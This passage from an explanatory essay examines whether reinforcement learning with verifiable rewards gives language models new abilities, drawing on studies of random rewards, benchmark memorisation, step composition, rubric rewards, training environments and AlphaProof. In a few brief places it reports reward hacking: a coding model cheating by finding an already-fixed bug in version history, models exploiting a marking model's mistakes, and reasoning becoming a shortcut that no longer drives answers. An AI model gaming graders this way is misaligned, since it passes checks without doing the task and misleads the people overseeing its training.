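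If those habits happen to be good ones, the score rises. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons about a problem by writing out computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the base model did this in about 65 percent of its answers and in more than 90 percent after training with spurious rewards. The score rose along with the habit. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors.)

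Random rewards may instead have simply helped Qwen2.5 recall answers from its pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of about the same size, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2 percent correctly. Its pretraining text must have included much of MATH-500.

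To check, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model past the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also found that the prompt format had lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so part of its apparent gain there came from adjusting to the format.

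Clipping and memorisation could both contribute to the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) traces that effect to clipping and to changes in how varied the model's output is. The researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen the training problems used in these experiments, but it may have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen2.5-Math also improved slightly on a clean test, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers think the training brought out abilities the model already had, for example by making the layout of its solutions more regular.

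Memorisation casts some doubt on Yue's result too. A base model that has seen a test can produce a remembered answer somewhere in 256 attempts, and that answer will be counted as one it could reach by reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model could complete 21 percent of MATH-500 problems and 4 of the 30 on AIME 2024, both of which Yue used. Reading the solutions by hand wouldn't catch this if the model had memorised them as well. The programming results are harder to explain this way, because one of the problem sets dates from August 2024 to January 2025, when Qwen2.5's pretraining was probably over, and it shows the same pattern. Memorisation probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' reach on the mathematics tests.

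### Reliable steps and long chains

The best argument that RL can create an ability concerns problems with several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that a model has to get every step right, so its chances multiply. If it gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ = 0.0024

or about once in 400 attempts. Now suppose that training raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent. The probability becomes

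0.7⁵ = 0.168

which is about one attempt in six. Each step became a little more than twice as reliable, and success on the whole problem became almost seventy times as likely. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success goes from 2 percent to 77 percent. The model could get there without ever practising a five-step problem.

To test this, they made up four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining them. In one, a state consists of three letters, and two states combine letter by letter by adding the letters' places in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with a single combination and tested them on chains of two to five. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a program generated the problems from unusual rules.

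The untrained models failed at many chains in all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps, the models could solve 22.6 percent of these chains. Wang and colleagues count a chain as solved if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. The average success rate on the newly solved chains was about 60 percent. For the trained models, the success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had mastered before, which fits the idea that RL sacrifices performance on a few problems to raise the average. The Qwen models declined much less.

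Wang and colleagues call this a genuinely new capability, although they grant that RLVR may not teach new knowledge. Yue and colleagues could accept all the figures and still say the ability was there before, because the base model could already produce every step and so, in principle, the whole chain. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a better than 90 percent chance in a thousand. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. If one success in a thousand tries is enough, RL mostly sharpens abilities that pretraining supplied, but if the model has to succeed dependably, RL creates new ones. Dependability seems the more relevant standard for the experience claim, which is about what improves AI systems.

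The evidence that RL teaches models the skill of combining steps is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the Countdown game, where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from a handful of numbers. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had met in training and with new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) before lopsided ones, and stayed weak on lopsided expressions that nest to the right, such as 30 − (9 − (5 − 2)).

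*Composition-RL* (2026) made training problems by joining existing ones, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. For example, a model might have to count the divisors of 360 and then add up that many odd numbers, starting from 1. After training on pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69.4 percent of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent after training on the separate problems. If success on each problem in a chain is independent, that corresponds to raising the success rate per problem from about 74 to 89 percent. A 30-billion-weight model went from 58.5 to 78.4 percent on the chains.

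*OMEGA* (2025) provides the main contrary evidence. It trained models on isolated mathematical skills, often to more than 69 percent accuracy, and then gave them problems that needed two skills at once. Gains carried over when the skills were closely related, but RL brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. RL may therefore be good at making known steps reliable and chaining similar ones, but poor at finding a method the model has never used.

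### Help at the edge of a model's reach

In standard RLVR, a model learns nothing from problems on which every rollout fails, and those are the problems that would extend its abilities. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed the training method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems it could just about solve and ten just beyond its reach, and ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

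Across five models and three mathematics tests, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the models' starting scores. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with Yue's finding. The starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. The new method made 226 of those solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved after training, so the models must also have lost 38 that they could solve before. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the new method on two of the three tests.

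This shows that the limit Yue found is not a fixed property of a base model. It is weaker evidence of what trial and error can do alone, because the gain may have come from the teacher's solutions. The teacher provided only twenty solutions in each round, though, far fewer than were used in the imitation of R1. The result seems closest to ordinary teaching, where a few worked examples let a student practise usefully on harder problems.

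### A different choice at one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to pinpoint where an RL model differs from its base model. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version they had trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, excluding the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised the single-attempt score from 10.00 to 19.32 percent.

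RL did more than make the model commit more firmly to what it already considered likely. Raising the probability of every possible answer to the fourth power and rescaling has that effect without any training. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, come out at about 0.84 and 0.16. On MATH-500 this lifted the base model from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while the RL model scored 84.4 percent. On AIME it brought no consistent gain.

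The next experiment combined the two models to generate each answer. At each position, if both models ranked the same token as most likely, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the RL model's top choice was used. This happened at about 4 percent of positions, and the combination scored 18.44 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from RL. On MATH-500, it recovered the entire gain.

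The base model wrote 96 percent of the words in the combined answers, but that doesn't mean it deserves 96 percent of the credit. The other 4 percent is about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one changes what the base model writes afterwards. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

Every answer from the combination began with the word "Alright", because the RL model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues made the unmodified base model start with that word and then continue on its own, its score rose from 10.00 to 13.23 percent, which is 35 percent of the gain from RL. They cite earlier work that found the cue in Qwen3's training data, so the word probably steers the model toward a kind of careful solution that appears there. Some of that text may well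 have come from other reasoning models.

Later choices add the remaining 5.2 points of the gain, with the opening unchanged. The RL model's specific tokens matter, because the score reaches only 14.74 percent when the base model's most likely token is used wherever the two models differ. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording, and very few were pause words such as "Wait".

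The RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, but copying this habit doesn't work. A rule that made the base model write "Wait" after certain formulas cut its score to 4.48 percent. In another test, all 282 answers that received six or more forced pauses were wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may make the model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. This fits the view that a model learns how to check its work in pretraining and when to check it through RL, though the study didn't test that directly.

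They also ran the comparison that Yue made, with 512 attempts per problem for the base and RL models and 256 for the combination.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Base model with the RL model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model matched the RL model only at 256 attempts. At that number of attempts, the combination beat the RL model by about 6 points, while a mixture that picked one model for each whole answer did no better than the RL model. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 10.7 points. The combination also runs two models at every step, so the comparison doesn't hold computation equal.

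This result weakens the inference from Yue's curves. An RL model may fall behind at large k because its answers have become too similar, even though the choices it has learned are still useful and can extend what the base model reaches. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that RL creates solutions the base model could never write. Their results put RL's contribution between the two camps' positions, at a few hundred choices per answer in a network that learned nearly everything else from text.

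### Tasks that no program can check

If RL improves a model's judgement about when to check and how to proceed, the benefit might extend to legal advice or history essays, where no verifier exists. So far there is little sign that it does on its own. R1-Zero, which was trained only on verifier rewards, won 24.7 percent of comparisons on general replies, and the 2025 study of RL scaling found that training on mathematics made almost no difference elsewhere.

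One reason may be that a rising score doesn't always come from better reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its written reasoning mattered to its answers. They cut the reasoning off at different points and checked whether the model's answer became less likely. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after RLVR than before, and in 18 it ended up hardly mattering. Where it hardly mattered, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. In those tasks, the RLVR model had learned a shortcut for one kind of puzzle, which doesn't transfer to others. Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR largely fixed the problem, another case of human or teacher-written text making trial and error more productive.

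Laboratories can also try to reward uncheckable tasks directly, rather than wait for transfer from checkable ones. The most popular method since 2025 uses rubrics, lists of weighted criteria like a teacher's marking scheme. Suppose a tenant asks about a clause in a lease. The rubric might give 5 points for explaining when the tenant may leave, 3 for mentioning the notice period and 2 for plain language. A reply that omits the notice period but meets the other two criteria gets 7 out of 10, and the model trains on a reward of 0.7. Another language model usually does the marking. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

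*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and found the combination better than either reward alone. Rubrics also help in mathematics, where they can penalise a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. A system called QuRL takes the criteria for each question from web pages, so people don't have to write every rubric by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that RLVR has spread to reading text in images and counting objects, but still needs a correct answer to compare with.

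Rubrics extend RL by bringing back human judgement, both from the people who wrote the criteria or the web pages and from a marking model trained on human text. They are more specific than the reward models in RLHF, so they are harder to satisfy with length and flattery alone. But a model trained long enough against a marker will probably learn to exploit the marker's mistakes, as happened with DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness.

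Some researchers have tried to do without any judgement of content. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of a model's reasoning. Their program sorts the sentences of an answer into groups of similar sentences and draws a line between two groups whenever a sentence from one follows a sentence from the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of lines on the shortest path between two groups. Three groups that all connect to each other have C = 1 and L = 1, which gives the highest possible reward of 1. Three groups in a row have C = 0 and L = 4/3, which gives 0.43. Whether any of the sentences is true makes no difference.

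On four mathematics tests, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight model from 64.5 to 72.2 percent, slightly more than training on correct answers did (71.7). On WildBench, a set of open-ended requests from real users, the reported gains were 30.4 percent with GRPO and 34.6 percent with PPO. These are the largest figures here for tasks whose answers can't be checked, and they need some caution. The model had already had reasoning training, and a reward that ignores content can hardly have taught it any mathematics. As with random rewards, the training seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. A longer run might also teach the model to collect the reward by cycling through three types of sentence.

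### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion weights, whereas the base model behind R1-Zero has 671 billion. The small models also received much less training. Yue's comparison of algorithms ran 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each, for a total of less than half a million, while R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. That comparison used 2,000 training problems and Zhang's experiment used about 17,000, while R1 used about 80,000. In most of these studies the model answered in a single response, while the leading laboratories now train on long tasks with tools.

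Some of the findings should hold for models of any size. Step probabilities multiply regardless of size, and any method that maximises average reward has a reason to give up rare successes. Memorised test questions are likely to be a problem for every model that learned from the web. The tie at 256 attempts is much less certain to hold, because it depends on how long the RL ran, how varied the problems were and how good the base model was. A larger base model might have more ability for RL to bring out, or it might solve hard problems often enough for RL to build on those successes. Either would raise the score, so the big gains at the frontier don't show which is happening. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME would look the same if its base model could already solve every problem within 256 attempts.

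The newest frontier models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Pretraining can't have supplied the answers, though it may have supplied every step. Finding out what RL contributed would require giving the base model the same problems and a very large number of attempts. DeepSeek released the weights of both its base model and R1-Zero, so anyone with enough computing power could run that comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the base models of their leading systems, so only they can run it on those systems.

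## Does checking answers count as learning from experience?

R1-Zero learned by trial and error from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. But Silver and Sutton mean more than that by learning from experience. They list four features that they expect to distinguish future agents from today's language models, and RLVR as laboratories practise it has only some of them.

### The four features

An agent in a long stream acts and observes for months or years, and what it learns one day changes what it does later. Silver and Sutton contrast this with a chat, where the model answers a user's question and little or nothing carries over to the next exchange. An agent in a stream can also pursue distant goals. One of their examples is a tutor that follows a person's progress in a new language over months or years. Such a tutor could assign a tedious month of verb drills because they would help the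 person later. A system that aims only to satisfy the current request has no reason to assign them.

Grounded actions and observations connect the agent to something besides a person reading its text. Running a program, filling in a web form and steering a telescope all count, provided the agent also perceives the result. Silver and Sutton point out that language models first learned to use tools largely from human examples. Training on the results of running code came later.

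A grounded reward measures what an action caused. Silver and Sutton contrast this with human prejudgement, where a person judges whether an action is good before it has had any effect. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging. Someone who bakes the cake, eats a slice and reports that it was delicious gives a grounded reward, even though the signal comes from a person. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that experience and human data can overlap. A dog learns only from what happens to it, and some of what happens to it involves people.

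An agent that plans from experience chooses actions using a world model that it keeps correcting. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that predicts how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, and revises its model when the readings differ from its predictions. They think an agent that reasons only in human terms will inherit people's mistaken assumptions.

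### Four systems compared

Silver and Sutton don't grade existing systems on these features, and some of the entries below are open to argument.

| System | Long stream | Grounded actions and observations | Grounded reward | Planning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR with a human answer key | No | No | Partly | No |
| Coding agent trained on running tests | No | Yes, inside a computer | Mostly | Partly |
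| Formal prover | No | Yes, inside a proof checker | Yes | Yes, but with rules it was given |
| Agent that carries lessons only in notes | Partly | Depends on the task | Often none | Partly |

When a model trains with an answer key, a person has already determined the correct answer, for example that 360 has 24 divisors. The model sees only its own text while it works, and the reward doesn't measure any effect of the answer. But an unusual solution that reaches 24 gets the same reward as a familiar one, so the key avoids the limit that Silver and Sutton attribute to human raters.

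Silver and Sutton seem undecided about this case. They present DeepSeek's work as an early sign of the transition to experience because it replaced expert data with data the model generated. But their description of the era of human data includes methods that train a model's reasoning to match "the correct answer, as determined by human experts", and they cite STaR. R1-Zero's rewards also came from matching answers. One could call its training run a stream, since the weights changed at each of 10,400 steps and every problem affected how the model approached later ones. But no goal extended from one problem to the next, and the model stopped learning when the run ended.

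A coding agent reads error messages it didn't write, and its reward depends on what its program does when it runs. That is a real consequence, though a person picked the tests in advance and no customer uses the program. The agent can also predict that a change will fix a bug, find out that it didn't, and adjust. After each attempt, the training software resets the project to its starting state.

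In a formal prover such as AlphaProof, the checker responds to each step, and its response doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proof. The prover also plans by searching ahead through possible steps. It doesn't have to learn a world model for this, because the checker's rules are exact and the designers supplied them.

An agent with frozen weights can keep a file of notes. After a failed run, it might write that the tests need a running database, then read that note before the next task. Silver and Sutton accept adaptation in context, so this agent has something like a stream of experience. It often gets no explicit reward and has to rely on error messages and complaints. By Sutton's stricter 2026 standard, it isn't learning at all, because its weights never change.

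### Mathematics and the empirical world

In his interview with Patel, Sutton set mathematics apart because "the empirical world has to be learned". In a formal proof, the rules determine what follows from each step. A program with unlimited time could list every proof up to a given length, so a prover learns where to look. But definitions don't determine how much force a new alloy will bear before it snaps, so someone has to test it.

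He made the point again in the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. He said that in Go and mathematics we already know how each move or operation changes the situation, but that the field has yet to build a system that learns a model and then plans with it. He admitted that someone might produce a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which he and Silver cite in their joint paper, is an obvious one, because it learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered itself.

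Despite this distinction, a mathematical system could still learn from experience. AlphaZero also had exact rules, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that its success made him feel vindicated. But the distinction does limit what we can infer from a gold medal in mathematics about work where nobody knows the rules.

Code falls between the two. A program's output is usually determined by its source code, its input and the machine, so running it is computation, much as in mathematics. But a programmer's job also depends on facts the source code doesn't determine, such as how an undocumented service will reply, what customers will do, and whether a colleague can extend the program next year. A researcher told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training-environment business for an Epoch AI newsletter, that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better design trade-offs.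 Only later consequences would show which solutions those are, long after the tests have finished.

Training also needs tasks that the model can repeat. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A laboratory can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a project, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. He thinks this partly explains why models learned to use websites and applications more slowly than they learned to code. He expected imitation websites to remove much of this obstacle, and progress has been quick since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3 percent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

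Laboratory experiments are harder to repeat. If one experiment takes three months, comparing 64 attempts at it would take a single laboratory 16 years and give the algorithm only one group of attempts at one problem. Silver and Sutton write that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they suggest that this may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

Their own example, a reward for finding a stronger material, avoids the delay by taking measurements from a simulator. The agent then learns how the simulator behaves, which is useful only as far as the simulator is accurate. Without a simulator, trial and error would have to work with far fewer attempts. Patel estimates that today's models are about a millionth as efficient as a person at learning from examples during training. He expects the same problem with starting a company or winning an election, where a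 single attempt takes months or years and nobody can replay it with one decision changed.

According to the essay, the laboratories are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will teach models general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors, and that these skills will work where practice is impossible. A manager at Scale AI told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells practice tasks, so it has reason to emphasise those limits, but the studies of smaller models also found little transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

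### What people still supply

People contribute to RLVR at every stage. They wrote most of the text used to train the base model, and they choose or write the problems, supply the answer keys or tests, and build the environments in which the model works. Barber and Denain define a task as an instruction plus a grader, and an environment as the actions open to the model together with everything that determines their effects. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates in an imitation of Airbnb, or build a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel. One such imitation can support hundreds of tasks.

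Most interviewees who gave a price put it at $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for a complex software task. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of Slack, the office messaging program. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant. OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

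After writing a task, people still have to adjust its difficulty to the model. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. People also have to close loopholes. For example, a coding model can cheat by finding a later version in the project's version history in which someone has already fixed the bug.

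The trade grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and other professionals to produce training material and judge models' answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent came from developers of large models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so about $400 million went to human experts in those six months.

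Not all of that money bought material for trial and error, because Mercor also sells evaluations and human feedback. But the company is moving towards trial and error. In July it bought Deeptune to build training environments (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026)), and in November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026)). The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. EconoTimes found no separate estimate for environments, so it is uncertain how much of the trade they make up.

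### Is a training task built-in knowledge?

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" warns researchers against building in their own ideas about how to solve a problem. A task with a grader mostly specifies what to achieve and leaves the method open. AlphaZero also needed people to give it the rules of Go and define winning. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. On this reading, the people who build environments supply goals and places to practise, and the essay's warning doesn't apply to them.

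RLVR's supply of practice problems grows only as fast as people can build them. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that his essay expresses a preference for methods that scale with computation over methods that scale with human input. Unlike self-play, RLVR uses up its problems, so the laboratory has to keep buying new ones. Javed's question about the engineers going on vacation also applies here. AlphaZero would have kept improving without them, while a coding model would work through its remaining tasks and then stop improving.

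Silver and Sutton offer a partial reply in their discussion of rewards, where they write that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". For example, a user might ask to get fitter, and a learned reward function would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's occasional reports of satisfaction would then correct the combination. The agent would learn mostly from these measurements and only a little from the user's opinions.

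Figures from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* suggest how the reply works out for environments. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, assumes 64 attempts per task in each training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and five runs that use the task, which makes

64 × 500,000 × 5 = 160 million tokens

of trial and error. About 94,000 such tasks would generate as many tokens as the 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. By volume, a small human input does support a great deal of practice, although repeated attempts at one task contain much less new information than the same amount of fresh text.

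The human share is larger when measured in money. At Mechanize's assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 160 million tokens cost $2,400, while the task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Computation therefore costs 1.2 to 12 times as much as the human work. The assumed price may well be higher than what a laboratory pays to run its own model, which would make the human share larger still. Patel expects AI to eventually build good copies of applications itself, and notes that rebuilding an application is also good practice for a coding model. If AI builds these copies on a large scale, the limited supply of human-built tasks will matter much less.

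### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's dislike of prepared training material is based on the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in 2024. The hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. More computing power doesn't remove the gap, because the environment also becomes more complex, partly due to the other agents in it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in the world couldn't fully model each other, because each is as complex as the other.

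A small agent in a big world has to keep learning even if the world never changes. Suppose a shop has 1,000 regular customers with fixed tastes, and its assistant can remember the tastes of only ten. If it learns ten in advance and never updates, it will know the current customer's taste about 1 percent of the time. Now suppose customers come in phases, with ten people visiting 20 times each in a month before another ten replace them. An assistant that overwrites its memory is wrong only on each person's first visit, so it is right 95 percent of the time. Sutton used similar reasoning when Patel asked how people become useful in a new job. They learn their particular part of the world, and nobody could have taught them all of it beforehand.

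Even if the big world hypothesis is true, an agent that has stopped learning may still succeed. Chess has far more positions than any network has weights, yet a chess program that has stopped learning beats every human player, because what it learned applies to positions it has never seen. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a common picture of reality as they improve. If that idea is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulator could act in the real world without further learning.

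In August 2026 Sutton applied his hypothesis to synthetic data, which he had called a big mistake, and to simulators. He told Sequoia Capital that a small program will generate a small world, and the wrong one. He said he couldn't get synthetic data about what his interviewers were thinking or about the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors. Javed gave the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. People would have to work out how to fly that way before they could generate data for it, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them to.

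One interviewer objected that companies successfully train self-driving cars largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulations, find where they differ from real roads, and repeatedly correct them. He would prefer agents to learn from simulators that they build themselves and can correct as soon as a prediction fails. Such a simulator is the world model in Silver and Sutton's fourth feature. His complaint about the engineering labor is reasonable, but it implies that skills learned in a corrected simulator can work outside it.

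Sutton's remark about small programs is also too strong. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes an artificial environment in which a larger agent always does better and the best agent of any fixed size never stops learning. Its example is a world that can carry out any computation, and very short rules can be enough to produce one. The better objection is that such a world, however big, isn't the real one. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* suggests that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check synthetic data. Laboratories use a lot of synthetic data anyway. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released about 10 trillion for pretraining.

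### How much deployed models learn

If the world is too big to learn in advance, an agent has to learn while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned before. Companies also have commercial reasons not to change a released model. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart said that customers trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, and that a model that changed for each user would raise security and consistency problems.

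In late 2026, the leading models still come out as fixed versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin. Some products update their weights from use. Cursor collects data from many users of its code-completion model, then updates the model in one batch. When Sequoia Capital interviewers raised this example, Javed accepted it as continual learning but called it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's habits. Naively updating the model on a single person's data would damage what it already knows.

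Most products store what they learn as text instead. Meta's Muse Wonder models, released in October, have an Active Memory feature that keeps information across conversations and retrieves it when it seems relevant (Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much this sort of memory helps. They built six tasks whose hidden regularities an agent can discover only by working on them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and it scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it uses. Halfway through, a change to the database makes some of its knowledge out of date. The measure of learning is

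(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 25 percent of what was available.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to its full history, gained 25.4 percent, compared with 18.2 percent when it kept its own notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with its full history and 7.8 percent with notes. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems designed to manage memory, though one such system, Mem0, matched it with GPT-5.4 at 20.2 percent. Agents often kept an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it. On three of the six tasks, even the best system learned almost nothing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Asawa and colleagues didn't try any method that changes the weights.

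Patel's essay considers the possibility that changing the weights is unnecessary. New employees may need six months to become productive, and a model could perhaps keep six months of experience in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, but an agent that produced one 500,000-token transcript each working day would produce more than 60 million tokens in six months. It would have to condense nearly all of that into notes, and in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, Sonnet lost more than a quarter of its gain when it worked from notes.

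## Have these systems gone beyond human knowledge?

An agent that learns little during deployment may still prove a theorem that nobody has proved before. Silver and Sutton's ceiling claim is that imitation alone can't take a system beyond what humans know. The claim is easiest to test in mathematics, because mathematicians know which problems are unsolved, and a proof checker can verify a proof before anyone understands it.

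### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is Silver and Sutton's main example of a system that went beyond its human data, since it generated a hundred million proofs, compared with a hundred thousand written by humans. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which Silver coauthored, describes the full method, in which people contributed a good deal more than those human proofs.

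DeepMind first pretrained AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. It then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 single steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. To create practice problems, a version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements, making many attempts at each problem. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand as examples for it. Many of Gemini's translations were wrong, but each was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning.

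During practice, AlphaProof receives the current assumptions and what remains to be proved, and it chooses a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. For example, if it has to prove that there is a prime larger than n, one useful tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. That factor must be larger than n because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new proof state or an error.

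Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a ten-step proof earns −10. The network learns to predict this total from any point in a proof, and these predictions guide the search through possible next steps. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need three and five more steps, the total counts as −5, the figure for the longer part, rather than −8. This rewards AlphaProof for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty. AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts. During reinforcement learning, one training example in ten still came from human data in Mathlib.

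AlphaProof's network learned things from practice that more search could not replace. By the end of training, it solved about 30 percent of past non-geometry International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search on each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for RLVR, where the base model caught up when it had enough attempts.

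AlphaProof could also continue training on a single hard problem by practising on hundreds of thousands of variants written by Gemini, such as simpler cases and generalisations. It solved 33.2 percent of the past Olympiad problems with two minutes of search on one chip, 43.7 percent with twelve hours, and 58.3 percent with 500 chip-days of this extra training per problem.

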